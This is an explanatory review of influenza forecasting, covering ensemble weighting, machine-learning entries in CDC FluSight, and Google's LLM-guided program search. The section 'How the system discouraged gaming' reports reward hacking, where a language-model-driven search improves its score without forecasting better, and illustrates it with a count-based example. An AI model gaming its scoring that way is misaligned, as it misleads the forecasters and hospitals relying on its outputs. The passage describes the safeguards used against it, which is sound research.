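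Taking the median of the models' forecasts protects an ensemble against absurd ones. If five models predict 90, 95, 100, 110 and 1,000 admissions, the mean is 279 and the median is 100. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) report in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* that the COVID-19 Forecast Hub switched from means to medians in July 2020 for this reason. The two methods scored about the same in most weeks, but the mean occasionally failed badly.

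### Weights are parameters too

Suppose model A's errors have a standard deviation of 10, model B's have one of 12, and their correlation is 0.6. The weight on A that minimizes the variance of the combined error is

(σ_B² − ρσ_Aσ_B) / (σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B) = (144 − 72) / (100 + 144 − 144) = 0.72

With this weight the variance is 92, compared with 100 for A alone and 97 for equal weights, a difference of only about 5 from equal weighting. Estimating the weight from n independent past forecasts adds about 92/n to the variance, so the estimated weight gives a lower variance than equal weights only if n is above about 20. Weekly forecasts are not independent, and with the correlations assumed earlier for the Diebold–Mariano test (0.6, 0.4 and 0.2), it takes 68 of them, or more than two seasons, to match 20 independent ones.

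Freely estimating the weights of M models from n independent observations increases the variance by at least a fraction (M − 1)/n, just as extra coefficients do in a regression. The increase grows with the number of models, and with 21 models and 100 observations it is at least 20%.

Economists call the frequent success of equal weights the forecast combination puzzle. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, report that most explanations centre on errors in estimating the weights. According to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), an estimated optimal weight can be further from the true optimum than an equal weight is. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) instead emphasizes that variability in the component models can overwhelm the effect of changing their weights.

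Learned weights can still do well when there is enough data. Wang and colleagues describe a method that came second in the M4 forecasting competition. The method used 42 features of each series to set weights for nine standard models, and could learn from the competition's 100,000 series.

### Three seasons of weighted influenza forecasts

Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, tested learned weights on FluSight's hospital admissions forecasts. They computed each model's relative WIS against the baseline over the previous two, four or six weeks. Model m's weight was then

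w_m = exp(−θ × relative WIS_m) / Σ exp(−θ × relative WIS)

where the sum runs over all the models. If θ is 0, all weights are equal. If θ is 5, a model with a relative WIS of 0.6 gets 2.7 times the weight of one with 0.8. Each week, Frutos and colleagues chose the θ that would have given the ensemble the lowest WIS over the same window, and they capped any model's weight at 0.3. They scored the component forecasts on data available at the time, which avoids the revision leakage described earlier.

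Even when θ is the only parameter to tune, the weights depend on noisy scores. A forecaster can score only forecasts whose outcomes are known. In a two-week window, those are one of last week's four national forecasts and two from the week before, so each model's weight is based on three scores. A six-week window has 18 scores, covering six different weeks.

The table shows each ensemble's WIS divided by that of the unweighted median, so a value below 1 means learned weights helped.

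| Ensemble | National 2022–23 | National 2023–24 | National 2024–25 | States 2022–23 | States 2023–24 | States 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted median, 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Weighted median, 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Weighted median, 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| Weighted mean, 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
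| Weighted mean, 4 weeks | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Weighted mean, 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.04 |
| Baseline | 1.43 | 1.36 | 1.78 | 1.37 | 1.35 | 1.66 |

In each season, at least one weighted ensemble beat the unweighted median, but nationally no single one beat it in all three seasons. The weighted means scored far worse than the baseline in 2022–23 and mostly better than the unweighted median in 2024–25. Their poor scores in 2022–23 came mainly from the outer quantiles. The six-week weighted mean's WIS was 3.59 times the unweighted median's, but the average error of its central forecast was only 39% higher. At least one model with substantial weight had probably submitted extremely high upper quantiles.

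Picking the best version after the season exaggerates the benefit. If an agency had adopted the previous season's national winner each autumn, it would have used the four-week median in 2023–24 and scored 1.11, then the six-week median in 2024–25 and scored 1.08. Both scores are worse than not weighting at all. The two medians were almost tied in 2022–23, so the agency could easily have picked the six-week version first, which would have scored 0.91 in 2023–24. For the states, the same rule would have given 0.97 and then 1.04.

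The state results are more favourable. All six versions beat the unweighted median in 2022–23, five did in 2023–24 and two did in 2024–25. Both two-week versions beat it in all three seasons. The state results may be better partly because the state weights use scores from about 50 places, which averages out some of the noise. But any one version would have a one-in-eight chance of beating the median in all three seasons by luck, and Frutos and colleagues tried six versions.

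Part of the gain may come from leaving out irregular contributors rather than from the weights. A model could join a trained ensemble only if it had submitted forecasts in every week of the window, which left just four to nine models for the states in 2022–23. The comparison was with the ensemble CDC actually used, which presumably included models with gaps in their records. The 2022–23 test also began in late November, just before the national peak, so it mostly covers the decline.

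### When recent accuracy misleads

Frutos and colleagues took their weighting formula from Ray, Brooks and colleagues, who had tested it on COVID-19 forecasts. During development, up to April 2021, trained ensembles forecast both cases and deaths better on average. Ray's team then fixed its methods, using the ten best models over the previous 12 weeks, and tracked their performance until March 2022. The weights continued to improve forecasts of deaths but made forecasts of cases worse.

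Ray, Brooks and colleagues attribute the difference to how consistently the component models performed. Reported cases give early warning of deaths, and a few models used them well throughout. Case forecasters had no comparable signal. In July 2021, only one model, Karlen-pypm, predicted the rapid rise of the Delta wave, and it had by far the best score. It then predicted continued growth as the wave subsided, and within weeks its score was the worst. The trained ensemble had given the model more weight just as its accuracy collapsed. Much the same happened with another model in the Omicron wave.

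A longer window might not prevent this, because the best model can depend on the phase of the epidemic. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* found that including one COVID-19 model worsened ensemble scores by up to 50% around December, as hospital pressure neared its peak. By the end of the season, the same model was better than average.

Frutos and colleagues found that influenza weights also shifted considerably within each season. They suggest that short windows may suit seasons that change rapidly, such as 2024–25, which had several peaks. The idea is plausible, but they formed it after seeing the results, and a forecaster in November does not know which kind of season is coming.

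### Weights learned from seven seasons

The FluSight Network, a group of four research teams, had a much longer record. The teams ran 21 fixed models on seven past seasons of ILI data, from 2010–11 to 2016–17 (Reich, McGowan and colleagues, 2019, *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts*). They forecast ILI one to four weeks ahead and each season's start, peak week and peak height. As far as possible, they used only data that had been available on each forecast date.

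The group specified its weighting schemes in advance and compared them by leaving out one season at a time. The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to values close to the outcome, so a higher score is better.

| Weights vary by | Free weights | Cross-validated score |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 20 | 0.400 |
| Model and type of target (weekly or seasonal) | 40 | 0.406 |
| Model and each of seven targets | 140 | 0.404 |
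| Model, target and region | 1,540 | 0.400 |

The scheme with 1,540 weights did no better than the one with 20. An intermediate number of weights worked best, as expected from the bias–variance tradeoff, but the margins are very small given only seven seasons of data.

The group entered the 40-weight version in the 2017–18 challenge and kept the weights fixed all season. It scored 0.337 in real time, against 0.321 for CDC's unweighted average of 28 models, and placed second among 29 entries. This is stronger evidence than a better score on past seasons would be, because the researchers chose one version before the season began, and the season was unusually severe. CDC adopted the approach the following year.

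This result does not isolate the effect of the weights, because more than two-thirds of the models in CDC's average were not in the Network's ensemble. The weighted ensemble also beat an equal average of the Network's own models, but some teams had contributed rough models meant to fill gaps in others, knowing that the weights could limit the influence of these models. The equal average counted them as much as any other model. The chosen ensemble gave meaningful weight to only 11 of the 21 models, so dropping poor or redundant ones may account for much of its advantage.

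### Adapting to irregular seasons in Hong Kong

Hong Kong has influenza epidemics in summer as well as winter, at unpredictable times. In a March 2024 preprint, *An adaptive weight ensemble approach to forecast influenza activity*, Tsang, Du and colleagues combined eight models, ranging from ARIMA to a transformer, to forecast ILI+ there from the current week to eight weeks ahead. They tested the ensembles on data from November 2007 to July 2019, excluding the 2009 pandemic period.

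The adaptive ensemble fits a penalized regression of past ILI+ values on the models' forecasts and uses the coefficients as weights. An observation's influence halves about every seven weeks, so the latest ten weeks have nearly two-thirds of the total influence. The ensemble reduced WIS by 46% compared with repeating the last observed value. From March 2023 to January 2024, after influenza returned, the reduction was 36%.

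In the main test, an equal average of the three models with the best past record reduced WIS by 29%. The adaptive ensemble's WIS was about 24% lower than that average's. The same regression without the fading memory did about as well as the equal average, so learning weights from the whole record brought almost no benefit. When Tsang and colleagues used the fading memory only to choose three models, and averaged those equally, the reduction was 40% rather than 29%. Most of the gain therefore came from switching quickly between models. The test was retrospective, which Tsang and colleagues acknowledge may make the results look too good.

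### Record length, stable models or an easy comparison?

The choice of comparison explains much of the apparent conflict with the FluSight results. CDC's unweighted national median reduced WIS by 26% to 44% relative to the baseline in the three seasons that Frutos and colleagues studied. The Hong Kong ensemble's 46% reduction is therefore less exceptional than it seems, though its lead over the equally weighted average is still larger than any in the FluSight table.

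A long record helps only if past accuracy predicts future accuracy. The FluSight Network could learn from seven seasons because its teams had run the same models on all of them. FluSight's entrants change from year to year, so Frutos and colleagues could not carry weights from one season into the next and had to wait six weeks each autumn before testing all the windows. A stable set of models was not enough in Hong Kong, where one team ran the same eight throughout but weights based on the whole record did not help.

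Nobody has distinguished between these explanations by applying short-window, long-record and equal weights to the same fixed set of influenza models over many seasons. Frutos and colleagues suggest also testing weights that start equal and change gradually as evidence accumulates during a season, which would limit the effect of a few lucky weeks. Until one method performs best more consistently, they consider the unweighted median the safer choice for FluSight.

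## How have machine-learning models done in real-time influenza forecasting?

The strictest test of a model is a forecast that the team files before anyone knows the outcome. The team has only the first, uncorrected reports, cannot train on the season it is forecasting and cannot replace a bad forecast afterwards. Lemaitre and Lessler filed forecasts during the 2023–24 season with Influpaint, the diffusion model that treats a season as a picture, and these ranked 24th of 27 by average WIS. When they later ran an improved version over the same season with corrected data, it ranked 5th of 33 models by total WIS. The two lists of competitors differ, and much of the gap may come from the improvements. But they made those improvements after seeing how the season went, which a team forecasting in real time cannot do.

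The 90% intervals that Lemaitre and Lessler submitted for 2024–25 contained only 53% of outcomes. When they later ran the improved version on the same season, its 90% intervals contained 85%.

Good real-time results can still reflect luck and the team's decisions as well as the algorithm. A team can submit several models, skip weeks or change a model mid-season. Delphi calls its own entry, CMU-TimeSeries, a "moving target" that changed several times, with weights that could differ from state to state.

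### Ten seasons of FluSight

CDC's review, *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, covers six seasons of ILI forecasts, from 2014–15 to 2019–20, and four seasons of hospital admissions forecasts, from 2021–22 to 2024–25. Statistical models generally did better than both mechanistic and machine-learning models in the ILI seasons, but the review found no consistent difference between model types in the admissions seasons.

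If overfitting were the only factor, flexible models should have fallen further behind when FluSight changed its target from ILI, which had a long record, to hospital admissions, which had a very short one. The opposite happened, perhaps because a short record also hurts simple models. For instance, the separate ARIMA models that Meyer and colleagues fitted to each state did worse than the last-value rule until they added estimated seasons. Modellers also lengthened the record, for example by using older signals in Flusion.

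The comparison may also be too weak to detect a real difference. The review used a rank-sum test, which checks whether one group ranks better than chance would produce. Mathis and colleagues labelled only two of the 16 submitted models they evaluated for 2022–23 as machine learning. With groups of two and 14, the test reaches the 5% level in favour of machine learning only if those two models rank first and second, or first and third.

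The review also found that teams with more years in the challenge tended to forecast more accurately, and the association was statistically significant in four seasons. A new team's poor forecasts with a neural network may therefore be due to the team's inexperience rather than the network.

### Which entries count as machine learning?

In its 2023–24 evaluation, CDC classified models by keywords in the teams' descriptions, so even a conventional Bayesian regression counted as machine learning. Models with no mechanistic or machine-learning keyword counted as statistical by default.

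The list of machine-learning terms did not include "transformer" or "XGBoost", so a model that its team described using only those terms would have been labeled statistical. CDC asked teams to review the labels, which probably caught some mistakes, and did not use the labels in scoring.

The labels for earlier seasons have similar problems. Mathis and colleagues label a random forest only as an ensemble and Influpaint as statistical, although Lemaitre and Lessler describe Influpaint as purely deep learning. Counting both models as machine learning would increase that group for 2022–23 from two to four. With groups this small, the scores of individual models are more informative than comparisons between types.

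### The first two admissions seasons

In 2021–22, only five of the 21 submitted models beat the baseline (six of 23 if CDC's own ensemble and the baseline itself are counted). In 2022–23, 11 of 16 did (12 of 18 with CDC's two models).

The improvement does not necessarily mean that the models got better. CDC scored the 2021–22 forecasts only from late February, when national admissions were comparatively low. The next season, admissions rose steeply and then fell steeply, and repeating last week's value forecasts poorly during both.

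The table gives the scores of four machine-learning entries from those seasons, with CMU-TimeSeries for comparison.

| Model | Method | Season | Relative WIS | Outcomes inside 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGroup-RandomForest | Random forest | 2021–22 | 0.91 | 95% |
| SGroup-RandomForest | Random forest | 2022–23 | 0.82 | 84% |
| MIGHTE-Nsemble | Ensemble with machine-learning components | 2022–23 | 0.73 | 82% |
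| VTSanghani-ExogModel | Machine learning | 2022–23 | 0.98 | 61% |
| Influpaint | Diffusion model | 2022–23 | 1.05 | 75% |
| CMU-TimeSeries | Quantile autoregression | 2021–22 | 0.74 | 90% |
| CMU-TimeSeries | Quantile autoregression | 2022–23 | 0.67 | 87% |

None of the four beat the autoregression, though MIGHTE-Nsemble came fairly close. The two weakest entries also had the narrowest intervals relative to their errors. An overfitted model would produce this pattern if its team set the intervals from training errors, which would be too small. But even the simple baseline's intervals were too narrow in 2022–23, so narrow intervals are not a reliable sign of overfitting.

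Lemaitre and Lessler found that the weeks generated by the first version of Influpaint did not join up properly with the observed ones, which harmed the model's calibration. On the log scale, it did slightly better than the baseline, with a relative WIS of 0.96.

### 2023–24: one clear success

Flusion was the only model to beat CDC's ensemble in 2023–24. Nine contributed models, including Influpaint, did worse than the baseline. Influpaint ranked 20th of 27 by relative weighted interval score, and its 50% intervals contained only 29% of outcomes.

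Machine-learning models therefore ranked near both the top and the bottom that season. Flusion relied mainly on gradient boosting and many years of pooled data, while Influpaint was a deep network still in development. One season with one model of each kind isn't enough to show how much of the difference came from the method rather than the data or the modellers' experience.

### 2024–25: rankings that depend on the score

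The 2024–25 season differed from the previous two. *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* (Redman and Mullany, 2026) reports that admissions rose late, peaked twice and passed 50,000 a week in early February 2025. Neither of the previous two seasons had exceeded 30,000 a week. CDC evaluated 38 models for the 2024–25 season.

PSI-PROF, from Predictive Science, had the best average WIS on the FluSight dashboard. Delphi reports a score of 128.6 for the model, against 139.7 for CMU-TimeSeries and 140.8 for CDC's ensemble. The ensemble's standing is less clear because Lemaitre and Lessler placed it 20th of 43 by total WIS, while in the ten-season review it was among the top performers every year.

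Both rankings can be right. The review used relative scores on the log scale, whereas a total of scores on raw counts depends mainly on large states in their busiest weeks, when the ensemble's median tends to be furthest from the outcome. A total can also favour a model with no forecasts for a few weeks, unless the evaluator fills in the missing scores.

Influpaint's rank also depends on the measure. Among 36 models, it came first by average WIS but 11th by relative WIS. Teams needed to submit only 70% of the forecasts to qualify, so simple averages can cover different weeks and places, and 11th is the safer estimate. That rank was still a large improvement on the previous year, but Influpaint's 50% intervals contained only 15% of outcomes.

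### Google's entry in 2025–26

*Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes its own forecasting programs. Google's team entered it in FluSight for 2025–26, and CDC (2026) lists Google_SAI-FluEns among the models with forecasts in February. *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* (Shamsi, 2026) reports that Google's model was the best in CDC's evaluation of that season.

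The system works in a loop:

1. A language model writes a complete forecasting program.
2. The system runs the program on past data and scores its forecasts.
3. A search procedure picks a promising program, and the language model revises it.
4. The system scores the new version and repeats the process, so that the programs form a tree in which each one branches off from the program it revised.
5. The system combines the forecasts of the resulting models into an ensemble.

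The earlier COVID-19 study of this approach tested its programs on revised data. The 2025–26 test was fully prospective, so no program could benefit from later corrections. This also rules out leakage through the language model, which may have been trained on accounts of past epidemics and could therefore write settings that suit them.

Martinson and colleagues report that Google's ensemble "consistently matched or outperformed" CDC's ensembles for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV, which could mean anything from a tie to a large lead. In CDC's 2025–26 evaluation of 39 influenza models, Google's ranked first and CDC's own ensemble ranked seventh. First place does not establish a large margin over the second-place model.

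CDC also found that 12 models, including its ensemble, beat the baseline in every jurisdiction, which is harder than beating it on average. In 2021–22, even the ensemble matched or beat the baseline in only 47 of 52 jurisdictions.

### How the system discouraged gaming

An automatic search will exploit any weakness in its scoring rule, improving its score without doing the intended job better. Researchers call this reward hacking. In experiments on past data, Martinson and colleagues found that measuring errors on a log scale prevented it.

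Scores based on plain counts are easier to exploit than scores on the log scale. Suppose one large state has 4,000 admissions, 40 small states have 20 each, and a program's forecasts are all off by 20%. The errors total 960 admissions, with 800 in the large state and 160 in the small ones. If a revision halves the error in the large state and doubles it in the small ones, the total falls to 720, even though the average percentage error rises from 20% to 39%. A search scored on plain counts would keep this revision, but one scored on the log scale would reject it.

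Using the log scale may also have helped Google in the competition, because CDC scores forecasts on that scale. A team that tunes its model on plain counts is optimizing a slightly different measure. The advantage is fair, but it could explain some of Google's lead.

The second safeguard is an automated judge that checks whether each program still follows the scientific theory it is meant to implement. Without it, the language model could start from equations for the spread of infection and gradually replace them with whatever scored best. Different branches of the search might then produce nearly the same program. The judge also makes it more likely that a program labelled as mechanistic is correctly labelled.

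### Why didn't the search overfit?

When a search compares many forecasting programs on only a few winters of data, one can win by luck, but luck mainly inflates the winner's score.

The table gives the winner's expected advantage over the average candidate, in relative WIS, when the candidates' true skill has a standard deviation of 0.05 and is again independent of their luck on the past data.

| Candidates | Standard deviation of luck | Apparent advantage | Real advantage |
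|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.06 |

The last two rows represent a short record, where luck affects the score much more than skill does. Nearly all of the apparent advantage is then false, but the wider search still finds a slightly better program. A modeller who trusted the past score would get much worse results in live use, but would not have done better by choosing a program at random.

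The main danger is that a program's skill and its luck on past winters are not independent. If the language model keeps adding special adjustments because each one improves the score on those winters, the search will favour overfitted programs, and searching for longer will make the forecasts worse.

The language model in Google's system starts from published forecasting methods and epidemic theory, so its candidates are mostly variations on sensible ideas. This leaves much less room for overfitting than a search over arbitrary programs, but it is not enough by itself. In the COVID-19 study, Aygün and colleagues found that nine of the programs from the search did worse than the baseline.

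Averaging the programs' forecasts further protects against overfitting, especially when the programs make different mistakes. Martinson and colleagues describe their programs as methodologically diverse, so the judge may have reduced overfitting indirectly by keeping the programs from converging.

Martinson and colleagues ran their experiments with the scoring rule and the judge on past seasons, so the live result can't show which safeguard mattered most. First place also doesn't prove that the system avoided overfitting altogether. Its programs may have done considerably worse in live use than on the data used to select them and still have beaten the competition. The most direct evidence of overfitting would be the difference between their live scores and their scores on the selection data.

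### What one winning season can show

Google's result shows that an automated system can compete with experienced teams under the same conditions, including late reports, but it is much weaker evidence that the system will win again.

Finishing first among 39 models is weaker evidence of skill than it seems. If all were equally good, any particular model would have had a 1 in 39 chance of winning, but one of them had to win, and the winner attracts attention only afterwards. The best-scoring model also changed each season: an autoregression in 2021–22, a mechanistic model in 2022–23, Flusion in 2023–24 and, by average WIS, PSI-PROF in 2024–25. The mechanistic model, MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH, improved from a relative WIS of 1.02 in 2021–22, worse than the baseline, to 0.61 the following season.

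The 2025–26 season was also fairly similar to earlier ones. Admissions peaked at the end of December, as they had two years before, and the peak's height fell between those of the two preceding seasons. Data from those winters therefore gave models examples of similar timing and scale. A season like 2024–25, with a late double peak of unprecedented size, would be a harder test of whether the programs can generalize.

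The system was also tried on two other diseases, and Martinson and colleagues report that it worked for RSV, even though there was little past data. This makes it less likely that the influenza result arose only because the programs happened to suit that season, although all three diseases were forecast in the same winter.

### Failures at the start and the peak

A model can do well over a whole season but forecast badly in the weeks when hospitals most need good forecasts. This has happened repeatedly with CDC's ensemble. In November 2022, as admissions rose steeply, its one-week-ahead 95% intervals contained only 29% of outcomes in the worst week. In 2023–24, its 50% intervals missed the national rise in November and the fall in January, and coverage was lowest at the peak. In 2025–26, even its 95% intervals missed the late-December rise and the mid-January fall.

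Results in Germany were similar, though the data were different. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026) describes a real-time project that used eight models to forecast mainly visits to general practitioners for acute respiratory infections and hospital admissions for severe ones. Neither measure is specific to influenza. The modellers first estimated how far late reports would raise the newest figures, then forecast from the corrected series.

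Most of the German models beat simple benchmarks, and their prediction intervals were well calibrated overall. But many models predicted curves that were too flat and turned down too early. For severe infections, they put the turning point in late January, but it came in mid-February. The combined forecast was among the best but, unlike in earlier projects, did not consistently beat the individual models.

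Part of the flatness comes from taking medians. Suppose three models each expect admissions to peak at 40,000, but in different weeks.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Model B | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 30,000 |
| Model C | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| Median | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |

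The median never exceeds 30,000, although all three models forecast a peak of 40,000. The median is a reasonable forecast for any single week, because nobody knows which week will be the peak. A planner who treats the weekly medians as the likely course of the epidemic will prepare for too few patients.

### Two opposite mistakes in one season

Individual models also fail at turning points. In 2024–25, Redman and Mullany entered a model that uses Hankel dynamic mode decomposition (Hankel-DMD). This method groups each value with several neighbouring ones and finds the linear rule that best predicts each group from the one before. Applying the rule repeatedly extends the current growth or decline into the future. Because the model uses only a sliding window of recent data, it does not take into account when earlier epidemics peaked.

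For the first five weeks, Hankel-DMD beat both the baseline and CMU-TimeSeries, correctly forecasting continued growth. CMU-TimeSeries predicted a smaller rise followed by a decline, a pattern Redman and Mullany think it had probably learned from the earlier, lower peaks of previous seasons. From January to late February, the positions reversed. Hankel-DMD kept extrapolating growth and greatly overestimated the peak, which left it with a poor average for the season.

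| Model | National WIS | State WIS |
|---|---|---|
| CMU-TimeSeries | 6,117 | 109.0 |
| Baseline | 7,210 | 162.8 |
| Hankel-DMD, as filed | 8,745 | 191.1 |
| Hankel-DMD, capped after the season | 6,276 | 142.5 |

For the last row, Redman and Mullany simply capped each forecast at the highest value recorded in that place over the previous two seasons. The cap greatly improved the score, even though the national peak was far above it. They tried this after the season, so it is not a real-time result. The cap would be dangerous in a severe winter because the model could not forecast a value above it.

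They also tested a version that searches the past for periods with similar dynamics and forecasts what happened next. This reduced the errors around the peak but brought back forecasts of decline before it. Using each version at the right time worked better than using either throughout, but a forecaster would have to recognize the peak as it arrived.

The same method had the lowest influenza errors in Canada of the four models with enough forecasts to evaluate, even though it overestimated the peak there too. But the Canadian hub reports the median score across the season, while FluSight reports the mean, so a few very bad weeks affect the Canadian score much less.

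### Overfitting or limits of predictability?

The evidence does not show that constrained models do clearly better at turning points than flexible ones, as they should if overfitting were the main cause of these failures. Mathis and colleagues found every type of model among both the best and the worst performers, and nearly all of the models were overconfident. The last-value baseline has almost no parameters to fit, yet it is wrong at every sharp turn because it always predicts that the latest value will continue.

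A short record can cause forecast errors even without overfitting. CMU-TimeSeries is a fairly simple model, and an even more constrained one trained on the same few winters could easily have predicted an early decline too. Stronger regularization would not fix this, but more seasons would help by including some late peaks.

Some of the difficulty is probably unavoidable. Suppose admissions grow by 40% a week before the peak and shrink by 30% a week after it. Admissions two weeks from now will be about half the current number if the peak is this week, and about double if it is two weeks away. Being unsure of the peak's timing by two weeks therefore gives a fourfold range, about the same as the range in CDC's forecast of November 2026. The number of people still susceptible helps to determine when growth stops, but surveillance data contain little direct information about it.

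White and León (2026), in *Forecastability of infectious disease time series*, try to measure how predictable a season is without using any particular forecasting model. They break the series into cycles of different lengths and calculate how evenly its variation is spread among them:

forecastability = 1 − (entropy of the spectral density) / log(2π)

The spectral density gives the share of variation at each frequency. Its entropy is highest when all frequencies contribute equally, as they do in pure noise, which therefore scores 0%. A single smooth wave scores close to 100%. Scores for influenza hospitalizations in California ranged from 19.5% in 2021–22 to 41.6% in 2017–18.

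White and León then compared forecastability with the accuracy of CDC's ensemble in each state. In both 2022–23 and 2023–24, each extra percentage point of forecastability was associated with a relative WIS about 0.01 lower for the ensemble. A state that scored 30% would be expected to have a relative WIS about 0.2 lower than one that scored 10%. White and León suggest that such differences between seasons could help explain why model rankings change so much from year to year.

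The measure does not explain why forecasts go wrong at turning points. It is calculated from the whole season, including weeks after the forecasts were made, and it depends heavily on how often hospitals report. In the California data, seasons with higher peaks scored as more forecastable, even though forecasts tend to be worst around a peak. A tall, smooth epidemic has a regular shape in hindsight, but while it is still growing, a forecaster doesn't know when or how high it will peak.

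Unpredictability also explains wrong medians better than it explains narrow intervals, because a forecaster who cannot tell when the peak will come can submit a wider range. Mathis and colleagues found that only one entry, LUcompUncertLab-humanjudgment, had 95% intervals that contained more than 80% of outcomes while admissions were rising and peaking between October 2022 and January 2023. As its name indicates, this entry used human judgement, and it submitted too few forecasts to qualify for the full-season ranking.
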